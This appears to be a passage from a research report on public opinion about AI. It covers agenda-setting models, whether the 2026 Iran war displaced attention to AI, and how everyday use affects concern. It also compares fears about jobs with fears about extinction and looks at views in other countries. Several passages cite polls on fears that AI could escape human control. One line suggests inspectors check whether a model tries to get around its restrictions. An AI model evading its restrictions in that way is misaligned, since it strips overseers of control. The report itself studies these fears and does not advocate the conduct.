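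Zhu's equation helps explain why an issue could stay at that level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes up 5% of the news and 1% of the public's answers, and that both shares are stable. Gains must then equal losses, so b × 5 × 99 = c × 95 × 1, which makes b about a fifth of c. This means a story about AI would be only a fifth as effective at changing people's priorities as a story about something else. If a war halved AI's share of the news, its share of answers would settle at about 0.5%, a fall that Gallup's poll is too small to detect reliably. If AI's share of the news doubled to 10%, its share of answers would still reach only about 2%. On these assumptions, the weak effect of each AI story matters more than competition for space in the news. If AI was hardly on the public agenda in the quieter weeks before a war, the war can't be the main reason it stays off.

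### Did the Iran war displace AI?

If attention is zero-sum, the war should have reduced attention to AI in March and April 2026. Surveys from those months don't show that it did, though they are a poor test. Mentions in Gallup's technology category rose slightly in April, when mentions of the war peaked, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

The Annenberg panel is more informative because it interviewed the same people twice, and awareness of AI was about as high in early summer as in late winter. So the war did not push AI out of most people's awareness for long. Awareness could still have dropped for a few weeks, since people interviewed in June would probably have forgotten hearing less about AI in March. Some of the first interviews may also have taken place after the fighting began.

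Counts of news stories and Google searches would be a better test, because they can show a change within days. The comparison would need daily figures from January to June 2026, with the same months of 2025 as a baseline. It would also have to account for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which made news in April. If AI coverage held up that month, the release might have hidden the effect of the war. If coverage of chatbots and jobs fell while coverage of hacking rose, a single total for AI would show neither change.

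In a preliminary test on his three issues, Zhu found that leaving out the rival issues exaggerated the effect of news on public concern by 30% to 78%. A researcher who looked only at AI coverage, and found that concern about AI fell when stories became scarcer, could make the same mistake, because the war might have reduced both.

A search for "AI" would also count articles about the war that mention AI, such as a report on software that helps choose targets. Such a report could draw attention to AI or away from it, depending on what readers remember.

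### AI as part of other issues

AI may hold public attention without being a separate issue on the public agenda if people encounter it through issues that are already there. They may blame a nearby data center for a high electricity bill, or a chatbot for the loss of a job. The war with Iran may also have led people to think about whether AI should choose the targets of military strikes. Opposition to letting it do so rose by 8 points among voters between August 2025 and October 2026, but no poll shows how much of that rise came from the war.

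Zhu borrows from Hilgartner and Bosk the idea that people attend first to problems that affect them directly, and may have little "surplus compassion" left for the rest. Most Americans would put an electricity bill in the first group and a warning about superintelligence in the second. Related issues can also reinforce each other. Zhu cites research on news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of one either reinforced the others or had no effect on them.

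Cooperation may be less common among the issues that AI is most likely to join. Peng and Zhu found that issues involving material values, such as economic security, were more likely to compete, while those involving "postmaterialist" values, such as self-expression, were more likely to cooperate. Jobs and household bills are material issues, so a voter who has just lost work might see AI as a distraction from the economy even if told that the two are connected.

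A bigger problem may be that coverage of AI draws attention to the economy instead. The recession of 1990 gained attention from other stories because reporters explained what those stories meant for the economy. Much of the coverage of AI also moves from the technology to its effect on jobs or electricity prices, so the readers it alarms may become more concerned about the economy. For AI to benefit as the recession did, reporters covering wages or the war would have to keep explaining what those stories meant for AI.

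Polls could also miss this kind of attention. If someone tells Gallup that "these data centers are doubling our electric bills", Gallup could count the answer under the cost of living, energy or technology. The cost of living is probably the most natural choice. In July, 11% of Americans gave an answer in that category. If one in twenty of them had blamed AI or data centers, counting those answers under AI would have added about half a point to its share, about as much as its average recorded share for the year. Even one in five would have added only about 2 points. Answers counted in other categories could therefore substantially change the trend in AI's share without making AI a leading issue.

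Pollsters could track concern about AI better by adding a second label to every answer that mentions it, whatever the answer's main category. Repeating this every year to 2029 would show whether AI was disappearing from people's answers or spreading into answers about other issues. Recording what people say about AI would also help, because politicians respond to the complaints they hear. A voter angry about her electricity bill may be satisfied when the data center pays for its own power, even if nobody tests the AI models it runs.

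## Does everyday use of AI raise concern or breed complacency?

War and inflation can push AI out of the news, but they don't stop people from using it. A nurse whose hospital adopts software that drafts her notes has a reason to care about AI whether or not it is in the headlines. So does a father whose daughter asks a chatbot to do her homework. If millions of people are in that position, concern could last through years when AI gets little coverage. But people also get used to things they handle every day. The nurse may check each draft closely in her first month and hardly glance at it by the end of the year.

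In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 58% of voters said AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years earlier. The Fox News poll had found that 53% saw little difference, so the measured share of people with a personal stake in AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

### Why familiar risks can feel smaller

The best-known research on why some risks frighten people more than others is by the psychologist Paul Slovic. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on many qualities. Two factors explained most of the differences. "Dread risk" is high when people feel they can't control a hazard, when it could kill many people at once, and when the people in danger aren't the ones who benefit. "Unknown risk" is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe,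 poorly understood or slow to show its harm.

Everyday use should make AI seem less unknown, but there is no obvious reason for it to reduce dread. Slovic found that dread mattered more than how unknown a hazard seemed, both in how risky ordinary people thought it was and in how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still feel that she has no say in whether her employer replaces her with one. Familiar hazards can also rank high. When members of the League of Women Voters ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk, they put motor vehicles second, behind nuclear power.

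Slovic thought familiarity also affected how society reacts to accidents. A train wreck can kill many people without causing much wider alarm because everyone understands trains, while a minor nuclear reactor accident can cause far more alarm because people take it as a sign of worse to come. If AI becomes as familiar as trains, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face might get less attention in 2029 than it did in 2026, even if people remain just as worried about AI.

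But much everyday contact with AI is involuntary, and people tend to tolerate risks better when they choose them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Having software reject a job application probably won't make AI seem harmless, even if asking a chatbot for recipes may.

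Habituation has limits too. In a 1966 review of animal research, Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer wrote that responses to weak stimuli fade fastest, while responses to very strong ones may hardly fade. A response usually recovers when the stimulus stops for a while, and a different, strong stimulus can restore it at once. Nobody has shown that unease about AI follows the same rules. If it does, a clerk could get used to a chatbot that writes her emails and be unsettled again when a new version can do the rest of her job.

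### Use and unease have both grown

Estimates of how many Americans use AI vary widely because pollsters define use differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults in a Pew survey used chatbots in February. Forty-four percent used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, though Pew had changed the question slightly. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that began on the same day as Pew's found that only 16% had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. "Interacting" can include reading the AI summaries above search results, which 60% of Pew's respondents did.

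The Rutgers survey recorded faster growth. In summer 2026, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Rutgers did not draw a random sample, so its percentages are less reliable than Pew's, but both surveys show use spreading quickly.

Americans' opinion of AI became more negative as more of them considered themselves knowledgeable about it, at least in the most recent year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports, from an annual survey conducted with Bentley University, that the share of adults who considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30.

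These figures don't show that using AI makes people more worried about it. The share of people who saw more harm than good fell 9 points from 40% in 2023, then rose 8 points. AI use was spreading in both periods, so it can't explain both changes by itself. Only young adults were clearly more negative in 2026 than ever before, because only 30% of them had seen more harm than good in 2023.

People's ratings of their own knowledge are also a doubtful measure of familiarity with AI. In a Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for all respondents. The 6-point rise in self-rated knowledge that Gallup found may therefore reflect greater confidence rather than greater knowledge.

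A Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 is better evidence that use and unease can grow together, because it measured both. According to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. With about 1,400 respondents in the latest poll, a change of 11 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

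By contrast, the national share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, at 52%, but some age groups have moved in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

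Concern about AI is rising among young people, who use it heavily, but their job prospects may explain this better than the idea that use creates a lasting stake. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) describes another Gallup survey, of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29. About half used AI daily or weekly, but the share who felt angry about it rose from 22% to 31% in a year, and the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. The oldest respondents were the angriest, which Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski attributed to worsening prospects for entry-level workers. If he is right, young people who never use AI should be angry as well.

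### Users are calmer than non-users

Comparing users with non-users at one point in time gives the opposite impression. Chapman University interviewed 1,221 American adults in April 2026 for its annual survey of fears. Forty-six percent of people who used AI weekly were afraid of AI harming politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it.

The 9-point gap is uncertain. If half the sample used AI weekly and a quarter never did, the gap's margin of error would be about 7 points, and weighting would widen it further. But other surveys found gaps in the same direction. The table below gives Annenberg's results by how often people had used AI in the past month. "Light" users had used it once or twice or a few times, and "heavy" users many times or almost every day.

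| AI use | Share of adults, Feb–Mar 2026 | Share of adults, Jun–Jul 2026 | Expected a negative impact on the US, Feb–Mar | Expected a negative impact on the US, Jun–Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 21% | 46% | 54% |
| Light | 45% | 45% | 47% | 40% |
| Heavy | 38% | 34% | 34% | 29% |
| All adults | 100% | 100% | 42% | 39% |

In both surveys, heavy users were less pessimistic than people who didn't use AI, by 12 points in late winter and 25 points in early summer. Reported use fell over those months, even though other surveys show it growing. Students' summer vacation can't fully explain the drop, because daily use also fell among people over 65.

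In the summer survey, 31% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on education, compared with 49% of non-users. But the two groups were about equally likely to expect harm to privacy (69% and 68%) and jobs (57% and 58%). Heavy users seem to have a better opinion of what AI can do for people, but to be just as concerned about harms that an individual can do little to prevent. This is roughly what Slovic's distinction between unknown and dreaded risks would predict. Rutgers also found little difference in general worry, which 48% of daily users and half of all adults reported.

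Part of the gap exists because people choose whether to use AI. In Verasight's *AI Adoption in 2026* (2026), 37% of non-users said they avoided AI because they didn't trust it, and 29% cited its effects on society, so their worry came before their decision not to use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten people who don't use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year. As people who were merely uninterested gradually take up AI, the remaining non-users may be an increasingly hostile group.

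In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, reporter David Brancaccio couldn't tell from the Chapman data whether familiarity had bred trust or whether people who like technology had been optimistic all along.

### What would happen if use spread

Suppose a share u of the population uses AI, a fraction A of users is afraid of it, and a fraction B of non-users is. The average level of fear is then:

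F = uA + (1 − u)B

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone either uses AI weekly or never uses it, with fear at Chapman's levels of 46% for users and 55% for non-users. If 40% of people are users, average fear is 0.4 × 46 + 0.6 × 55, or 51.4%. If use spreads to 70% and each group's level of fear stays the same, the average falls to 48.7%.

If average fear rose by 8 points over the same period, as the "more harm" share did in Gallup's survey, it would reach 59.4%. For that to happen, fear within the groups would have to rise by nearly 11 points. That rise couldn't come from people moving from the more fearful group to the less fearful one as use spreads.

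Wider use of AI can also make a country only somewhat more complacent. Even if everyone went from never using AI to using it weekly, and adopted weekly users' attitudes, fear would fall by only 9 points, and one year of bad news about jobs could reverse that.

But new users may stay as fearful as they were before. If the 30% who start using AI in this example do, the average among users rises from 46% to about 50%, while the national average stays at 51.4% because nobody has changed their mind. A rise in fear among users is therefore evidence that using AI frightened them only if the same people became more afraid.

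In the Annenberg panel, national pessimism about AI fell by 2.4 points between late winter and summer. The change in the mix of users and non-users would by itself have raised it by about half a point, so changes within the groups must account for a fall of about 3 points. Yet pessimism rose by 8 points among non-users. Some people who disliked AI may have stopped using it, which would make non-users look more hostile and light users look friendlier. Grouping people by their first answer about use would help settle this, but Annenberg's published tables regroup them each time.

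### What using AI does to people's views

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning who uses AI. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023, all with ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT for three work tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute between colleagues, and told the others not to use it. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group had more positive views of AI. They were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, and no more likely to think their own jobs were at risk.

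This is the best evidence that first-hand use calms people. However, participants usually finished the survey in about half an hour, and anyone unwilling to open a ChatGPT account could not take part. Their reactions to brief use of ChatGPT in 2023 may also be a poor guide to how people would feel after working alongside a much more capable system for three years.

The same experiment found that people who used ChatGPT expressed more support for progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI but thought others would need help. Using AI could therefore make people less afraid of it while still giving them a reason to want political action.

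Workers who use AI more tend to be more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). People who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among users in similar occupations and demographic groups, those who used it ten hours more a week gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher on average.

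Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by watching it do their work. Users with above-average fears were more likely to use it for tasks such as programming, while those with lower fears more often used it for writing. The explanation is plausible, but a programmer who already expects to be replaced might also use AI more to keep up. Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on job openings or layoffs, so these workers were not reacting to widespread dismissals around them.

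Annenberg's spring survey doesn't confirm the pattern. Thirty-one percent of heavy users and 26% of non-users worried about losing their job or hours to AI, but 43% of the non-users didn't have a job. Among people who were working, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users were worried, and the survey had too few non-users to show whether the groups really differ. Annenberg also asked about any use of AI, including at home, and home use may not teach people much about their jobs.

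Employers can also affect how threatening AI seems. Gallup found that frequent users were the most concerned about displacement, but employees who felt strongly that their organization cared about their wellbeing were six or seven points less likely to be concerned. Workers' fear of AI may partly reflect what they expect their employers to do with it.

Small studies that followed people over time suggest that using AI changes which risks they worry about. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at a state transportation department before and after a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Worry about accuracy fell from 76% to 46% in one group of participants and from 67% to 33% in another, while worry about job skills and work practices grew. The study had no comparison group that didn't use Copilot, so it can't show how much of this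 came from the trial and how much from news about AI.

The closest thing to evidence of habituation comes from *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, but both their negative and positive attitudes toward it weakened. The average score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17, and the score for positive ones from 3.84 to 3.65. This suggests that people can become complacent about AI without coming to trust it, though the study is too small to show how common this is.

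### Social media and microwave ovens

Microwave ovens are one technology that stopped being controversial. In the early 1970s, many Americans worried about radiation leaking from them. The federal government limited leakage in 1971, and in 1973 Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, declined to recommend any model because it couldn't be sure they were safe. About a quarter of American households had a microwave by 1986, and more than 90% did by 1997. Some people still distrust them, but they aren't a political issue.

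Social media remained controversial after it became ordinary. The share of American adults who used it rose from about 5% in 2005 to about 72% in 2021. In 2020, Pew Research Center found that 64% of American adults thought it had a mostly negative effect on how things were going in the country. Teenagers, who grew up with it, became more critical. The share who thought it had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in 2024, though only 14% said this of its effect on themselves.

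Social media shows that near-universal use of a technology doesn't have to end public concern about it. People get used to using it without settling the argument about what it does to others. Companies can change what users see overnight, and every year a new group of parents has to decide whether to let their children join. A microwave oven, by contrast, does much the same thing after twenty years, and the injuries people feared never became common. AI is more like social media in these respects, since its products change constantly and many of the feared harms fall on children, workers or society as a whole. Two hand-picked examples can't show whether concern is more likely to persist or fade.

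Social media has also caused lasting concern without lasting salience. Gallup would probably put anyone who named it as the country's most important problem in its tiny technology category, along with the people who name AI. That category stayed tiny in 2026 even though, according to Marketplace, AI harming the political process ranked third among fears in Chapman's survey, just behind another world war.

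## Would lasting attention to AI extend to catastrophic risk?

AI could stay as controversial as social media without catastrophic risk becoming a big part of the debate. In 2029, a governor might campaign on electricity bills, a school board might ban chatbots, and a union might strike over automated call centers, all without needing to mention extinction or the loss of human control.

Concern about AI's everyday harms could reduce attention to catastrophic risk, because busy parents and senators deal with the most immediate problems and never get to the stranger ones. It could also increase that attention, if people who have come to distrust AI companies over jobs or children find it easier to believe that those companies could lose control of their systems. Or the two concerns could rise and fall for separate reasons.

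### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Most of the debate about crowding out has been about whether concern over catastrophic risk displaces concern over present harms. In 2023, for example, critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from biased decisions and other harms AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

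*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested for this distraction. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone.

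The headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point rise could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

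The only sign of distraction came from the second experiment, in which participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction for multiple tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

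These experiments are good evidence that reading about one kind of AI harm doesn't make people dismiss another, and they fit earlier research that found little sign that people have a fixed amount of worry. They are weaker evidence about salience, because someone rating harms one at a time can call all of them serious. Participants also answered soon after reading, so the experiments can't show how months of news coverage would affect people's views.

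For the late 2020s, it matters more whether news about AI's effects on jobs or children changes how much people worry about catastrophe. Researchers don't appear to have published a direct test of this. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, and one group in their third experiment read about immediate harms and then rated catastrophic ones, but in their article they test only the effects of the headlines about catastrophe.

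Crowding out could also happen in institutions even if it doesn't happen in people's minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a state senator who can sponsor only one AI bill a year may choose one on children's chatbots because parents keep phoning her office, even if she is as worried as ever about losing control of AI. A survey of her opinions would miss this effect. But some offices can't easily drop catastrophic risk, since New York and California have already passed laws aimed at severe harm from the most powerful models.

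### Eight in ten want AI under human control

At first glance, AP-NORC's September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults suggests that the public already cares about catastrophic risk. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. If both shares were exactly 80%, at least 60% of adults must have rated both goals that highly, so concern for workers was not displacing support for human control.

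Only about half of respondents gave a high rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so they did not simply approve of everything on the list.

Even so, the 8 in 10 are weak evidence of salience. AP-NORC gave respondents the goal, and they didn't have to give anything up to support it. Most people would probably also say the government should treat preventing bridge collapses as very important, but few of them think about bridges when they vote. Respondents who want "human control" could also be worried about a superintelligent system seizing power, a bank's software rejecting loans or a driverless truck. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, said job losses were his main concern about AI, then brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*.

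Fewer people choose loss of control as their greater concern when they have to pick between AI threats. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or escaping human control, and they leaned toward the economy. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. A third is still a large group, but both questions compared AI threats only with each other, not with other issues such as food prices.

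Americans have agreed with statements about catastrophic risk from AI for years without making it a political priority. In July 2023, according to Kestin and Soares, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Axios reported that in polling from the same month, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. More than three years later, AI still ranked near the bottom of lists of voters' top issues.

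Some people may also hold these beliefs loosely. Android Central (2025) described a Yahoo/YouGov poll in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. Many respondents probably had no particular disaster in mind, although the two answers are compatible, since people could use an AI less intelligent than humans to build terrible weapons.

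### Fear of extinction and fear for jobs

If everyday harms carried fear of catastrophe along, the two kinds of concern should rise and fall together. YouGov has asked about both.

| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI to affect society negatively | Workers who expect fewer jobs in their industry | Workers concerned about their own job, hours or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
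| August 2024 | | | 48% | 34% |
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% | | |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% | | |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% | 31% | 35% |
| April 2026 | | 46% | 41% | 36% |
| September 2026 | About 50% | | | |

YouGov noted in 2025 that fear of extinction had risen while workers had become much less likely to expect AI to cut jobs in their industry. Workers' concern about their own jobs hardly changed. It was also 35% in both July 2023 and March 2024, while fear of extinction was falling. Concern about jobs may have dipped briefly in late 2024, when MarketingProfs reported that 72% were not concerned about losing work to AI, so the two fears could have reached their lowest points at the same time. But fear of extinction followed people's general view of AI's effect on society more closely than it did their expectations about jobs.

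The series also shows little sign that intense fear grew in its first two years. YouGov found that 19% of people were very concerned about AI causing human extinction in April 2023, 18% that November and 16% in June 2025. Those who are very concerned are the most likely to join a campaign or change their vote. In April 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

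Much of the later increase may have come after the winter of 2026. In March, YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, the figure for AI alone should have been no higher, yet by September it was about 50%. Either fear of AI grew quickly in those six months, or naming AI in the question makes people more worried.

Among liberals, the different concerns did rise together. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) found that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026. YouGov found that fear of extinction among liberals rose by 19 points over roughly the same period. The share of all Democrats who expected AI to reduce jobs also rose from 58% in 2024 to 75%.

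That doesn't show that fear for jobs caused fear of extinction. Many liberals dislike President Trump and the technology executives who work with him, and this could have made them more negative about AI in every respect. General concern about AI can also fall without much change in fear of extinction. It fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans in Pew's surveys, while fear of extinction among conservatives stayed almost level in YouGov's. The comparison is rough because the two pollsters define the groups differently.

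People on both the right and the left fear AI taking over. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, as were 63% of very conservative voters. A Politico poll in September, as reported by The Blaze, found that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61% on the right and 72% on the left.

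Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cited the Politico poll and argued that fear of extinction and anger about data centers were "two distinct channels of opposition". The polls mostly support this view. If the two move separately, several more years of disputes over jobs and electricity could keep AI in politics without making voters much more worried about catastrophe. But a general turn against AI would probably increase both kinds of opposition.

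### Jobs first, or loss of control?

Some advocates want to win public support by focusing on jobs, children and data centers, while others want to talk openly about losing control of AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for starting with everyday harms. They work for campaigning and policy organizations and want to build public demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk.

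In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so nobody could give every message a high score. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about human extinction came last.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay most attention to things that could happen to them. They also note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the famous warnings of 2023, whereas searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This is weak evidence that a concrete harm can make people look for rules on AI in general.

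The message test has limits. It used only three messages per theme, and a single badly received one noticeably lowered the average for mental health. It also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the public resignations of 2026. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people may respond better to a catastrophe they can already picture than to an argument about superintelligence.

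Jobs may also be harder to campaign on than the scores suggest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely thought of it as a political issue, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. YouGov (2026) also found that 61% of people expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own life a lot.

The main objection to the jobs-first strategy is that politicians tend to fix the problem people complain about. A fund for laid-off workers or an age limit on chatbots would do nothing to stop a powerful model from escaping its developer's control. Someone who joined a campaign to protect children might stop campaigning once the age limit passed. The message test doesn't resolve this objection, because it measured which messages people found compelling, not whether people who respond to a message about jobs later care about catastrophe.

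Some policies would address both everyday harms and catastrophic risk. Outside inspectors could check whether a company's chatbot encourages self-harm and whether its strongest model tries to get around its restrictions. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A coalition could campaign for such standards by focusing on everyday harms, and the standards could also cover catastrophic risk as long as people worried about it helped write the details.

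Nate Soares, who spoke about extinction at the Harvard event, prefers to warn of it directly. A direct warning gives the public a reason to stop or slow dangerous development, whereas complaints about lost jobs can lead to compensation instead. It also avoids the charge that campaigners are hiding their real motive. His audience became somewhat more worried, but people can worry about a risk without changing how they vote.

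Jain thinks opinion could move quickly once the danger stops being theoretical. He compared AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade** would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison suits unemployment better than extinction, because voters can punish a party after losing their jobs, but they would have to react to a smaller accident before a catastrophe. So far, the share who say AI could get out of control has not moved much after such accidents.

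Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he believed it was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters in October 2026 that the United States falling behind China was "an important concern" but "not top of mind for most Americans, nor should it be". He thought it more pressing that AI could take people's jobs or threaten human health and safety. Readers who see only the quoted words could easily mistake them for a comment about catastrophic risk.

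## Does the outlook differ outside the United States?

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI, so their opinions are a poor guide to the rest of the world. Many surveys have measured concern about AI in other countries, but very few have asked people to weigh it against other issues. The salience of AI abroad is therefore much less certain than the level of concern.

### A third of people, or hardly anyone

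Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a survey published in June 2026. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, Zhang and Johnson reported in *AI becomes a top global concern*. AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. People commonly mentioned job losses and criminal misuse, and many described AI that "takes control".

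Gallup's most-important-problem question gives a very different impression. Gallup first asked it worldwide between March and October 2025, interviewing about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) sorted the answers into 12 broad categories. The economy came first in 71 countries and had a median of 23%, followed by work (10%), politics (8%) and safety (7%). Some people who named work may have been thinking of AI. But no category outside the top four had a median above 7%, and any answers about AI could have made up only part of one of those categories.

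Much of the difference comes from the questions the polls ask. Gallup asks about the country's biggest problem now, so a shopkeeper in Lagos who can't afford fuel for his generator would probably name the economy. If Public First asked him about the next five years, he could choose both the economy and AI, though he might not have thought of AI without the prompt.

The percentage also depends on how many concerns each person can pick. If everyone picks five from a list of 15, the average concern will be chosen by a third of respondents. AI's rank is therefore more informative than its percentage, but combining 15 countries can make the rank misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of people in every country chose AI, while 40% chose immigration in the eight richer countries and 15% did in the seven poorer ones. Immigration would average about 28%, so AI would rank higher overall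 even though immigration ranked higher in every richer country, where it most often decides elections.

### Why poorer countries are more hopeful

In the Public First survey, the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. A larger study from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar but milder divide. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. In advanced economies, 38% thought so and 37% thought the opposite, so rich countries as a group were divided rather than pessimistic.

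People in the more hopeful countries are not necessarily less afraid of AI. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026*, 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific countries said AI products excited them, compared with 39% in Europe, but similar shares said the products made them nervous (52% in Asia-Pacific and 50% in Europe). North Americans were less excited than people in either region, at 29%, and more nervous, at 65%.

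Zhang and Johnson mention several possible reasons for the divide. Fear that AI will replace office and entry-level workers is especially strong in rich countries, while people in developing countries often expect AI to bring growth and opportunity. Nigeria also has a young workforce that is comfortable with technology. Youth is a doubtful explanation, though, since American adults under 30 have become more worried about AI than older Americans.

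Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences between countries either. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and one of the most optimistic about AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of research, more than 60% of people in Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while about two-thirds of people in the United States and Canada expected the reverse. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a divide even among rich Western countries.

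Trust in government may explain part of the pattern. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans. Someone who expects the government to deal with a danger has less reason to worry about it. But people who like AI may also be more willing to trust whoever regulates it, and national averages can't separate the two explanations.

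The surveys probably exaggerate the divide. The Melbourne study and the Ipsos surveys interviewed people online, and in poorer countries people who answer online surveys tend to be younger, more urban and better educated. The Melbourne study still found differences between countries after accounting for age and education, but no adjustment can show the views of people who are never online. The AI Index also uses Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Survey* (2026), which Google commissioned.

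Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used in-person interviews in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria. Across 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that being mainly excited was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries.

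Opinion in the hopeful countries can also change. The share of Indians who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country Ipsos surveyed. In 17 of the 28 countries Ipsos polled in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Nervousness was higher in every country in 2026 than in 2022, when the series began, but almost all of the increase came in the first year, as ChatGPT spread. Pew's American figures follow the same pattern, which suggests that ChatGPT raised concern in many countries and that later news has added little.

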